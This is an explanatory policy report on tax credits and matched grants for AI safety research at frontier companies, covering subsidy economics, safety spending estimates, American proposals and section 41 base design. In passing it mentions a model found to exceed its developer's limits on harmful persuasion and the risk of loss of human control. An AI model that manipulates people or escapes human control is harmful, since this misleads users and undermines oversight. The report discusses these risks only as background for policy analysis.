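# Tax credits and matched subsidies for private AI safety research

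## Why governments subsidize private research, and what AI companies spend on safety

Governments in most rich countries pay part of the cost of private companies' research, some of it through grants and much of it through lower taxes for companies that spend on research. Some legal scholars and advocacy groups want governments to offer a special subsidy of this kind for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to understand how they work, or to measure and reduce the harm they could do. The main recipients would be frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models available. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind.

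These companies have a lot of money and already do some safety research. So supporters of the subsidy have to show not only that the research is valuable, but also that companies would do too little of it on their own and that public money would lead to more of it, rather than pay for work they would have done anyway.

### Why companies may do too little

The usual justification for these subsidies is spillover, the benefit from research that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out the argument around 1960. Suppose a project would cost a company $10 million and earn it $8 million, while competitors who learn from the results and customers who get better products would gain another $6 million. Society would gain $4 million overall, but the company would lose $2 million, so it drops the project. A subsidy of a little over $2 million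 would make the project profitable for the company. Patents and secrecy let a company keep more of the benefit, but they also slow down everyone else's use of the results.

Companies may have even less incentive to fund safety research than other research. In 1959 Volvo put the three-point seat belt into its cars and let other carmakers use the design. Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, holds Volvo up as a model for AI companies in *Catalytic Regulation*, but explains why few are likely to follow it. A company that publishes a new safety technique has paid to develop it, and its rivals get it free, which Arbel calls the "appropriability problem". Where safety does help sell a product, the company has a reason to keep the technique to itself, so other companies' products get no safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that much of the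 cost is fixed and upfront, so a company pays it in full however little it later earns back.

A company has a fairly good reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad answers, because customers notice and can leave. Trout argues that markets do much less to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm people who are not customers. Courts can make the company pay those people, but only up to what it owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage loses at most $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to guard against the rest. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, bases its case for a safety research credit on this gap. It argues that AI companies collect the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the worst risks, which include large system failures, malicious use and loss of human control. Competition makes the problem worse, since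 a company that moves people from new products to safety may lose customers to one that does not.

The argument applies more strongly to some kinds of safety research than to others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so companies had a strong reason to pay for it themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists usefulness as one of three commercial motives for safety work. The others are reputation, which helps a company hire and sell, and the need to comply with regulation. The paper also points out that companies sometimes have good reason not to publish, for example when a paper on defenses would teach attackers how to get past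 them. Unpublished research has less spillover, at least to other companies, though it may still make outsiders safer.

### Deductions, credits and matched grants

A government can lower the cost of research in several ways, and the differences matter a good deal to a company that pays little tax. A deduction reduces the company's taxable income, so at the United States federal corporate rate of 21%, a dollar of deduction is worth 21 cents. A tax credit reduces the tax bill itself, so a dollar of credit is worth a dollar if the company owes at least that much. If it owes less, an ordinary credit leaves part of the benefit unused that year, though the law may let the company carry it forward. With a refundable credit, the government pays the difference in cash. Under a matched grant, or matched subsidy, the government contributes a set proportion of what the company puts in, regardless of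 its tax bill.

The table below applies this to $10 million of research. It assumes a 25% credit, a grant that matches the company's money one for one, and a company that deducts its own spending as a business expense.

| Form of support | Cost to a company with ample tax to pay | Cost that year to a company that owes no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | $7.9 million | $10 million |
| Deduction and ordinary 25% credit | $5.4 million | $10 million |
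| Deduction and refundable 25% credit | $5.4 million | $7.5 million |
| One-for-one matched grant | $3.95 million | $5 million |

The deduction saves the profitable company $2.1 million, and the credit saves it another $2.5 million. Under the grant, it spends only $5 million, and deducting that saves $1.05 million. Legislators can make a credit worth less than its stated amount by reducing the deduction by the amount of the credit. If the company can deduct only $7.5 million because it received a $2.5 million credit, it pays $525,000 more in tax, which reduces the credit's value to $1.975 million.

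The right-hand column matters for AI because a company can spend billions on research and still have little taxable profit. Readers can't tell from a company's published accounts which column it belongs in. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026 but still showed a loss of about $80 billion, because its rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Paper losses like this need not lower a company's tax.

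Credits and grants also differ in who chooses the work. A company claiming a credit picks its own projects, and the tax authority may check afterwards whether they qualified. Officials or their advisers usually read a grant proposal before paying.

### New research, windfall and relabeling

None of this shows how much additional research a government gets for its money. Suppose a company has a research budget of $100 million and raises it to $110 million in response to a 25% credit on all research spending. It collects a credit of $27.5 million, and the country gets $10 million of research that would not otherwise have existed. Economists call this extra research additionality. The $25 million paid on the original $100 million is windfall, a subsidy for research the company would have done anyway.

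So each public dollar bought about 36 cents of new research. For each public dollar to buy a full dollar of new research, the company would have had to raise its budget by a third, to $133 million. The policy could still be worthwhile, since the new research may be worth far more to the public than it cost, and the windfall is a transfer to shareholders rather than a loss of real resources. But taxpayers have to provide the $25 million, which they could have spent on something else.

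Now suppose that the company also relabels $10 million of ordinary product engineering from other departments as research. It now claims a credit on $120 million and receives $30 million, including $2.5 million for the relabeled work. A statistician who sees only the company's reports will conclude that research rose by $20 million, or 67 cents for each public dollar, when the true figure is 33 cents. Companies have many opportunities to relabel work as AI safety research because the same experiment can often serve two purposes.

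Even the genuine $10 million may not buy $10 million of work. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of qualified people does not grow quickly. When a government adds money, employers bid against each other for the same researchers, and part of the subsidy ends up in higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that United States federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Employers who got no federal money had to pay the higher salaries as well. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. By that measure, the company's $10 million would buy between $6.7 million and $7.7 million of extra work.

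It is unclear how strongly this applies to AI safety. Experienced safety researchers are few, which suggests a large effect on pay that would also affect universities and nonprofit groups. On the other hand, much of the cost of AI research is computing power rather than salaries, and capability researchers, who work on making AI systems able to do more, have many of the same skills. If better pay draws some of them into safety, that is roughly what supporters of a subsidy want, although it takes years to lead to additional research.

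### What AI companies spend on safety

The windfall from a safety credit would depend on how much companies already spend on safety, and there is little public evidence of that. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make the broadest claim, that AI companies put "tens to hundreds of times more" into the power of their systems than into safety. They say this in their article's abstract about the industry as a whole, without giving a year or defining safety. The range is also very wide, since safety would get about 9% of the combined total at ten to one but only a third of 1% at three hundred to one.

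Company accounts reveal little about how much AI companies spend on safety. The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than Merck's or Eli Lilly's. That total includes both safety and capability research.

Anthropic proposed three measures for AI developers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, including how they divide their computing power, or compute. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If all the rest was capability work, the ratio of capability to safety compute was about 16 to 1, at the low end of the range that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give.

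This is one company's estimate of its own work in a single week, and Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety to protect than most. It plans to let outside evaluators check figures of this kind. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not measure the whole effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The share of staff or money could well be higher. For lack of a better figure, applying the 6% to $9.74 billion gives about $580 million for the half year. A 25% credit on that would be worth about $146 million to a company that, by Mowshowitz's count, had $131 billion on hand.

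A company's reported safety spending can vary several-fold depending on what it counts. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such monitoring means watching what AI systems do and stepping in when something looks wrong. It may prevent a lot of harm, but it is an operating cost, not research. A company that counted it could report far more safety spending than Anthropic's 6% without doing any additional research.

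The best-known figure is a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later the company disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never got anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the whole company, not just one team, and that it was keeping to it.

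Arbel writes that the team ended up with "only 1% to 2%", but Kahn's sources gave no such measurement. One of them used nearly the same numbers to show how vague the promise was, because nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The promise also referred to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had kept it in full, the team's share of a growing total would have been well under 20%. The episode does support the weaker claim that a well-funded company gave its most prominent safety team much less than it had announced.

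Arbel argues for subsidizing companies that don't need the money because a credit would make safety work cheaper relative to everything else when a research director decides where the next engineers or chips should go. This reasoning is sound, but the OpenAI case suggests a limit. If chips are scarce, a company that gives some to a safety team gives up whatever else it would have done with them, and that may be worth far more than their price. A 25% credit on the price might not change the decision much.

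The effect of a credit would also depend heavily on which safety research it covered. Delaney and colleagues collected the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. This measures published output, not spending, and leaves out unpublished work. Better use of human feedback accounted for 31 papers, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, for 19. Two papers dealt with safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. One covered "model organisms", small models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test safety techniques on them, and none covered the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on these last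 three topics. The counts will have changed since 2024, but if that judgment is right, a credit for work on human feedback would mostly pay companies for research they would do anyway, and the same money would buy more new research on topics they have little commercial reason to study.

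## American proposals for an AI safety research credit

Since early 2025, an advocacy group and a pair of law professors have each proposed that the United States give AI companies a tax credit for safety research. Neither proposal limits the credit to topics that companies have little commercial reason to study.

### The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress on technology policy, published its two-page *AI Security Tax Incentive* in March 2025. Companies would get a credit worth 25% of what they spent on AI security research and "responsible development", on top of existing research tax breaks. The group argues that commercial pressure leads companies to put release dates ahead of safety. It cites two examples from OpenAI: the superalignment team and GPT-4o, a model that the company reportedly hurried through safety testing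 in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. After the launch, an internal analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limits on harmful persuasion.

Spending would qualify if it went to one of eight areas:

- alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with human values
- safety, which here means robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- transparency, including ways to interpret and explain what a model does
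- security against attacks and unauthorized access
- governance, such as oversight frameworks and risk management
- bias and fairness
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration, or how people and AI systems can work together well

The list covers much more than work on dangerous AI. Any company that sells a chatbot has to study how people work with it, and customers and privacy laws already push companies to protect data. A company with a large product team could claim a lot under those two headings alone. The list has no heading for evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, although hurried evaluations are half of the group's case against OpenAI. A company would have to claim them as safety or as risk management.

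To get the credit, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation of the plan, Haykel writes that this rule makes the credit pay for new research rather than existing work.

The company would also have to publish its findings, though it could hold back details for security reasons. This would give the public the spillover it is paying for, but a company would have a reason not to claim the credit if keeping a technique secret was worth more to it than 25% of the cost. For valuable techniques, Arbel suggests instead that the company patent them and license them to anyone at a modest royalty, which would recover some of its costs from rivals. Haykel says publication would also let outsiders judge whether the credit was producing worthwhile research, and leaves it to the agencies to decide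 what a company must publish.

The last condition is a public safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. The group's memo uses Anthropic's name for this, Responsible Scaling Policy, and Haykel uses OpenAI's, Preparedness Framework. The framework would have to cover risk assessment, security, transparency, human oversight and incident response, among other things. Haykel adds "if-then" commitments, which state what the developer will do if a model crosses a given threshold of dangerous ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks when Haykel wrote, so the condition would have required little of them and would matter more to a developer that had none. A company could break its own framework and still keep the credit, since the condition only requires it to maintain, update and publish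 one.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, but would not have to. The credit would expire after ten years, which the group considers long enough for companies to plan their investments. The expiry date would force Congress to review whether the credit had worked.

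### What the credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates the plan with an imaginary developer, Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying spending. Applying a 25% rate to that spending gives $10 million, which Haykel then calls the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. That describes an exemption, not a credit. At the 21% federal rate, exempting $10 million of income would save Matrix $2.1 million in tax, while a $10 million credit would save it $10 million.

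| How the law treats the $10 million | Matrix's tax bill | Tax saved | Saved per dollar of safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $210 million | none | none |
| Credit against the tax bill | $200 million | $10 million | 25 cents |
| Income exempt from tax | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | about 5 cents |

Haykel and the memo both refer to a 25% credit throughout, so the group presumably means the larger sum. A bill that followed the wording of the example would give companies about a fifth of that, or 5 cents on the dollar, which is unlikely to change many research budgets.

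The example also omits Matrix's spending the year before, which determines whether it qualifies for the credit. Haykel applies the 25% rate to the whole $40 million. If Matrix had spent $39 million the previous year, it would collect $10 million after raising its budget by $1 million, and if it had spent $41 million, it would collect nothing. If Congress paid the credit only on the increase, Matrix would get $250,000 in the first case. The memo's wording allows either design, but a company's incentive to spend more would be very different under each.

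Matrix is also profitable. For developers that run at a loss, Haykel suggests in a footnote that Congress could make the credit refundable, or let companies transfer or trade it. If the credit were transferable, a company that owes no tax could sell it to one that does, usually at a discount, so part of the subsidy would go to the buyer.

### A credit for research, another for buyers, and penalties

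Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan is more ambitious. They circulated a draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, in 2025 and published a revised version in the *SMU Law Review* in 2026. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes four parts.

The first is a research subsidy that would give companies credits for documented safety spending and let them deduct the cost of safety investments faster. Eligible work would include alignment research, tests of how models hold up under attack, interpretability, and training staff to design secure systems, though staff training is not research. The subsidy is based on the orphan drug credit, which Congress created in 1983 for research on treatments for rare diseases. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that nobody can yet measure AI safety the way a drug regulator measures whether a medicine works. They propose starting with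 broad categories of spending that the tax authority can verify and refining them over time, because waiting for perfect measures would favor capability research.

The second part is a credit for customers who buy AI systems that meet a recognized safety standard, such as one from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. In Arbel's example, a business choosing between two AI providers would get a 10% tax credit on every token, the unit of text by which providers charge, if it chose the certified one. Arbel compares this with American tax breaks for efficient appliances and cars, which led manufacturers in South Korea, Japan and China to redesign products for American buyers. A buyer's credit could likewise influence foreign AI developers, whom an American research credit might never reach.

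A buyer's credit could cost far more than the research credit because it would apply to purchases customers already make. The Treasury would give up $1 billion for every $10 billion Americans spent on certified services. By comparison, a 25% credit on all of Anthropic's safety research would cost about $290 million a year, according to a rough estimate from its compute figures. If most leading models earned the certificate, the government would mainly be subsidizing the use of AI. The credit would improve safety only if the standard was demanding enough that some popular models failed it.

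A credit that relied on certificates would also need someone competent to issue them. An auditor points out in *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim* that financial auditors follow a published method, can be sued and can lose their licenses, while the AI industry has no equivalent. AI developers usually run their own tests, interpret the results and decide whether they passed.

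The third part would impose a tax surcharge on companies that deployed unsafe systems. It would also let the government take back, or "recapture", a company's credits if its AI caused a serious safety failure. The fourth part would spend the penalty revenue on independent safety research and better safety benchmarks. Eyal-Cohen has also drafted a model recapture law outside AI. As TaxProf Blog's *SSRN Review Roundup* (2026) describes it, the law would tie tax breaks for innovation to a company's environmental, social and governance record and take them back by a predictable formula.

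The abstract of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's published article lists only three mechanisms: the research credit, the buyer's credit, and the use of recaptured benefits to fund public safety work. It does not mention surcharges, and it presents the plan as suited to a government determined to win an AI race against China.

If recapture is the only penalty, it is much weaker than a surcharge, because a company can lose no more than it has received. A developer that had claimed $100 million in credits and then caused an accident that cost the public $5 billion would lose $100 million, while a rival that had done no safety research and claimed no credits would lose nothing after an identical accident. A cautious company might decide that the credit was not worth the risk of an argument with the IRS after every incident. Recapture revenue would also be an unreliable source of money for independent research,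 since it would arrive only after something had gone wrong.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of an AI provider and the businesses that build on its product, gives some support for combining rewards with penalties. In the model, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the government has to fund them. Audits and fines also raise safety investment and need no extra funding, but they make the technology less profitable and could slow its adoption. The businesses in the model want safety because they bear the losses from failures, so the results are weaker evidence about accidents that mostly harm outsiders, which are the main reason Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give for a credit.

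### Would a credit change what companies do?

Arbel justifies subsidizing companies that are not short of money by pointing to the orphan drug credit. Drug companies could already afford research on rare diseases, but the credit made it more attractive compared with other uses of their money. Lawmakers could adjust the rate of a safety credit, lowering it if AI progress stalled and raising it if progress continued.

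A credit is more likely to move a company from capability research to safety research when the two are worth similar amounts to the company. Suppose a company has enough chips for only one of two projects, each costing $10 million. The safety project would be worth $9 million to the company and the capability project $11 million, so it would lose $1 million on the first and gain $1 million on the second. A 25% credit cuts the cost of the safety project to $7.5 million, so the company would gain $1.5 million from it and would switch. If the capability project were worth $20 million, the company would gain $10 million from it and would still choose it even if the government paid the entire cost of the safety project, because the safety project would then bring a gain of only $9 million.

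Nobody has published figures showing which of these cases is more common inside AI companies. In *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Samuel concluded that the idea had more problems than benefits. Samuel imagined letting companies deduct an extra 50% of what they pay safety researchers. At the 21% tax rate, that would save $105,000 on $1 million of salaries, less than half of what a 25% credit would save. Samuel thought the rewards for a breakthrough in capability might be orders of magnitude larger than any tax benefit, so companies would leave their safety budgets unchanged and keep the tax savings. Samuel expected more from companies that already meant to raise safety spending, whether out of concern or under pressure from their boards or the public. But those companies might have spent the money anyway.

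Another objection in the post is that a credit rewards spending rather than safety. A company gets the same credit for spending $50 million on a method that fails as for spending it on one that works. Research credits in general work this way, for the sensible reason that a tax official can check a payroll but cannot easily check whether an AI system has become safer. But a company could therefore satisfy the rules with research that is genuine but useless. Publication under the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal would at least let other researchers notice this.

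The most serious objection to the subsidy, according to Arbel, is that safety research is hard to tell from capability work. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present capability gains as progress on safety. But Arbel doubts that companies would exploit this. They already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into it would be "economically irrational", especially given the damage to their reputations if the public found out.

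That may be right about diverting money, but a company can relabel some of its planned capability research as safety research without diverting any. This takes some paperwork, but tax departments routinely pursue savings of a few million dollars. The threat to reputation is also weaker than it sounds, because American tax returns are confidential, and competitors and journalists would not normally learn what a company had claimed.

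Arbel's two arguments are also in tension. If capability research is so profitable that companies wouldn't bother to game a modest subsidy, the same subsidy may be too small to move engineers into safety. The arguments could both hold if companies have many safety projects that are nearly profitable. A small credit would then matter a great deal for those projects and hardly at all for the rest of the company.

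Arbel writes that the law review article deals with mislabeled research through attestation, in which someone formally vouches for a claim, and audits, in which someone else checks it. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, the 2025 draft would require companies to keep detailed safety documentation. The IRS would draw on its experience with ordinary research claims and use industry benchmarks as they emerged. Who vouches matters a lot, because accountants treat a company's statement about its own work as weak evidence. Benchmarks on which scores rise with general ability would also let capability research qualify for the credit.

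Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also acknowledge that tax agencies may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and would need retraining or outside help. The natural source of help is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office within NIST that tests AI models. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to give the center a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another House bill would authorize $10 million for the center for the 2027 fiscal year. Matrix alone would collect the same amount, and the center would also have its other work to do.

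### What Congress has done

Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was starting to press Republicans to include its credit in the 2025 budget bill, which Republicans could pass through the Senate without Democratic votes. Axios judged that lawmakers would accept a financial incentive more readily than new rules, for which Republicans had "virtually no appetite".

Congress passed the bill in July 2025 without the credit. The House version had included a different AI measure, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The law again let companies deduct the full cost of domestic research at once, instead of over five years as required since 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn’t a Victory, It’s a Reset* (2025) welcomed this as the repair of an old mistake. The change lowers the cost of AI safety and capability research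 by the same proportion, so it does not address Arbel's allocation problem.

Members of Congress have since proposed several AI-related tax credits, but for training people rather than for research. According to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, one House bill would refund 30% of what employers spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and another would pay 50% of the cost of cybersecurity training. To fund safety research itself, lawmakers have proposed prizes and grants instead. A Senate bill would have the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million for solving difficult AI problems, which could include the safety and transparency of AI systems. A House bill, described in Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*, would give grants to researchers and developers who study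 and build safer models.

A related idea is a tax break for companies whose models pass an independent security audit. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in September 2025 whether the United States or the United Kingdom would enact one before 2029, neither country had moved beyond proposals for this either. As of December 2026, no American law appears to have created a credit specifically for AI safety research.

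South Korea has come closer than the United States to a tax credit for AI safety research. In 2025 it added AI to its list of "national strategic technologies", which lets large companies take 30 to 40% of their qualifying research spending off their tax bills. This credit is more generous than the American proposals, but it also covers capability research, so it gives companies little reason to move people from that work to safety.

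OpenAI has also asked for a broader change to the existing research credit. It wants the Treasury to revise the rules so that the credit covers more of the computing capacity that AI companies rent in other firms' data centers. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports the request. Other proposals would tax AI. Senators Bernie Sanders and Mark Kelly have called for such taxes, as has Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy*.

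Both American proposals were written on the assumption that Congress would not regulate AI, but by the autumn of 2026 this was already changing. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill in September. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quoted an AI governance expert who saw support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on safety frameworks and incidents.

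This weakens the argument that a credit is the best policy available. Arbel also argues that regulators do not yet know what to require and that subsidized research would help them find out, a point that does not depend on the political mood. But if Congress made testing compulsory, a credit that covered the required tests would pay companies for obeying the law, unless its drafters excluded that work.

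## The United States research credit: paying for all research or only for growth

The United States already pays for part of companies' AI safety research through its general research credit, section 41 of the tax code. The credit dates from 1981, and Guenther (2022), in *Federal Research Tax Credit*, counts 16 temporary extensions before Congress made it permanent in 2015. From the start, Congress has tried to pay only for additional research by setting a base, a level of spending above which the credit begins. A safety credit limited to new research would also need a base, and the base Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed repeats some old mistakes.

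### Which safety research already qualifies

A project has to pass four tests, which the IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) explains to its examiners:

1. The company does not yet know whether it can make or improve something, how to do it, or which design is right, and it experiments to find out.
2. The work relies on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
3. The company intends to use the results in a new or improved "business component", meaning a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses in its own business.
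4. At least 80% of the activity consists of experimentation, in which the company identifies what is uncertain, proposes one or more solutions and evaluates them. The aim has to be better function, performance, reliability or quality, as opposed to style.

The standard for qualifying research is fairly low. Since 2004 a company has not had to discover anything new to its field, so it can claim the credit for working out a technique that a competitor found earlier and kept secret.

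Much AI safety research would pass these tests. Suppose a team compares three training methods to see which best stops a chatbot from inventing legal citations. The team faces a real uncertainty, uses computer science, has a product in mind and runs experiments. Interpretability research would usually pass too, if the company means to use the findings on its own models. The third test is harder to meet for work done mainly to benefit the field, such as training small models to misbehave and publishing the results, because examiners ask the company to tie each project to a particular product or process.

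Several exclusions also affect safety work. Routine quality testing does not count, so running standard tests for dangerous abilities before each release may not qualify, though inventing a new test probably does. Companies and the IRS have argued for decades about which testing is routine. Debugging a product already on sale does not count either, which would exclude much of the monitoring of released models. The social and behavioral sciences are also excluded, so a study of how chatbots change people's political opinions would not qualify, and neither would much of the governance work that the Americans for Responsible Innovation credit would cover. Finally, the law excludes research done abroad and research that someone else pays for, so a company with a matched grant can't claim the credit on the government's share.

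Qualifying costs are wages, supplies, rented computing and 65% of payments to outside researchers. Buildings, equipment and overhead do not qualify. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Tax Policy* (2009) that wages made up about 69% of claimed research spending in 2005, and supplies and contractors almost all the rest. AI research needs far more computing. A company that rents chips for an experiment can count the rent, but one that uses its own chips cannot count their cost. This favors Anthropic, which has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing according to Mowshowitz, over Google, which owns many of its data centers.

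### How a moving base cancels the credit

The 1981 credit paid 25% of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned the company 25 cents that year, but it also raised the average by 33 cents in each of the next three years, which reduced each of those years' credits by about 8 cents. The subsidy therefore amounted to an interest-free loan of 25 cents.

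A short formula gives the value of the loan. Let *c* be the credit rate, *k* the share of the three-year average that counts as the base, and *r* the interest rate at which the company discounts future money. An extra dollar of research then earns:

c[1 − (k/3)(1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + 1/(1+r)³)]

For the 1981 credit, *c* is 25% and *k* is 1. At an interest rate of 5%, the three fractions sum to 2.723, so by the formula, the credit that Congress advertised as 25% cut the cost of additional research by only 2.3%.

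The formula assumes that the company earns the credit every year. If a company is below its base this year but expects to be above it later, an extra dollar of research earns no credit now and still reduces later credits. Its effective rate is negative, so the credit slightly discourages it from doing research.

Starting in 1990, Congress replaced the moving base with one that a company could not raise by its own spending, so extra research no longer reduced future credits. This version, still the "regular" credit, pays 20% of research spending above a base equal to the company's ratio of research to sales in 1984 to 1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. But the base went out of date. By 2005 some companies earned nothing on additional research and others earned up to 13%, depending more on their finances in the 1980s than on their current plans. Many could no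 longer find the records they needed to prove their base.

Newer companies start with an assumed ratio of research spending to sales of 3%, which gives a young AI company with large research costs and small past sales a very small base. Congress foresaw similar cases and set a minimum base of half the current year's research spending, so such a company in effect gets a credit of 10% of its research spending. In 2005, about 71% of the companies claiming any version of the credit used the regular version and were subject to this minimum.

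Since the mid-2000s, companies have been able to choose a simplified credit instead. It pays 14% of research spending above half the company's average over the previous three years, so *k* is 0.5 and the formula gives 7.6%. Companies must also reduce their research deduction by the amount of the credit, which lowers the 7.6% to about 6% at the 21% corporate tax rate.

Congress could reduce the windfall by raising the base, but that would also weaken the incentive. With a base equal to the full three-year average, the simplified credit would be worth only 1.3% of an extra dollar of research spending. GAO simulated bases of 75% and 100% of the average and found that many more large companies would face negative rates on extra spending.

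### Four designs for the same developer

The table compares four credits for a hypothetical developer that spent $25 million, $50 million and $100 million on safety research in the last three years and spends $150 million this year. The credits are shown before the reduction in the deduction. The last column assumes that a 1% cut in the cost of research leads a company to do 1% more of it.

| Design | Credit this year | Value of an extra dollar | New research per public dollar |
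|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all safety spending | $37.5 million | 25 cents | 80 cents |
| 14% above half the three-year average | $16.9 million | 7.6 cents | 63 cents |
| 25% of the growth over last year | $12.5 million | 1.2 cents | 14 cents |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: 25% of everything, if above last year | $37.5 million | 25 cents, if next year's spending is higher still | 80 cents |

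The growth credit costs the government the least and also produces the least research per dollar. When the base is last year's spending, an extra dollar of research earns the company 25 cents of credit this year but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents, so the company gains only the value of the one-year delay, 1.2 cents. It still collects $12.5 million for growth that would almost all have happened without the credit.

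The same credit produces much more new research per dollar when a company grows slowly. If spending rose from $100 million to $105 million, the government would pay $1.25 million and get about 99 cents of new research per dollar, more than from the volume credit. A base is an estimate of what a company would have spent without the subsidy, and last year's spending is a decent estimate for a maker of industrial pumps but a very poor one for AI developers. The investor research site Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. If its safety spending grew at a similar rate, any base drawn from past years would be a small fraction of what it already planned to spend.

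Rising share prices would make the problem worse. Section 41 counts employees' gains on company stock as wages, a reading that the US Tax Court upheld in 1992 in a case involving Apple. If a safety credit used the same definition, an AI company's safety spending could jump in the year it went public because its researchers' shares had become valuable, even if they did no more research than before.

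The condition that Haykel relies on to reward new research has no effect on the developer in the table, because a company growing by half would pass the threshold anyway, so the credit costs as much as a credit on all spending.

The condition matters more to a company near the threshold, where, as with Matrix, a small change in spending decides whether it gets the whole credit or none. Economists call this a notch. If last year's total was $100 million, a company that would otherwise have spent $80 million could spend just over $20 million on worthless projects, collect $25 million and come out almost $5 million ahead. It could also reach the threshold at almost no cost by relabeling $20 million of product work. Any company whose spending would otherwise have fallen by less than a quarter could profit in the same way.

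Companies could also shift spending between years. A developer that spends a steady $100 million a year never qualifies, but if it alternates between $90 million and $110 million, it collects $27.5 million every second year for the same research. After a large one-off project, a company has to spend even more the following year or lose its entire credit.

Congress could remove the notch by paying only on spending above last year's level, but that is the growth credit in the table's third row.

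### A base tied to safety's share of research

The main argument for a safety credit concerns how companies divide their research between safety and capability, so the base could be set as a share of a company's total research spending. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on research last year, including $100 million on safety, and spends $2 billion this year, including $150 million on safety. Safety's share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%, yet a 25% credit on all safety spending would pay the company $37.5 million. If the base were 10% of this year's research, or $200 million, the company would get nothing unless it spent more than that on safety.

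If the law fixed the 10% in advance, the incentive would be strong. An extra dollar of safety research would earn 22.5 cents of credit rather than 25, because it would also raise total research, and therefore the base, by 10 cents. An extra dollar of capability research would raise the base by the same amount and reduce the company's credit by 2.5 cents, which would act as a very small tax on capability research.

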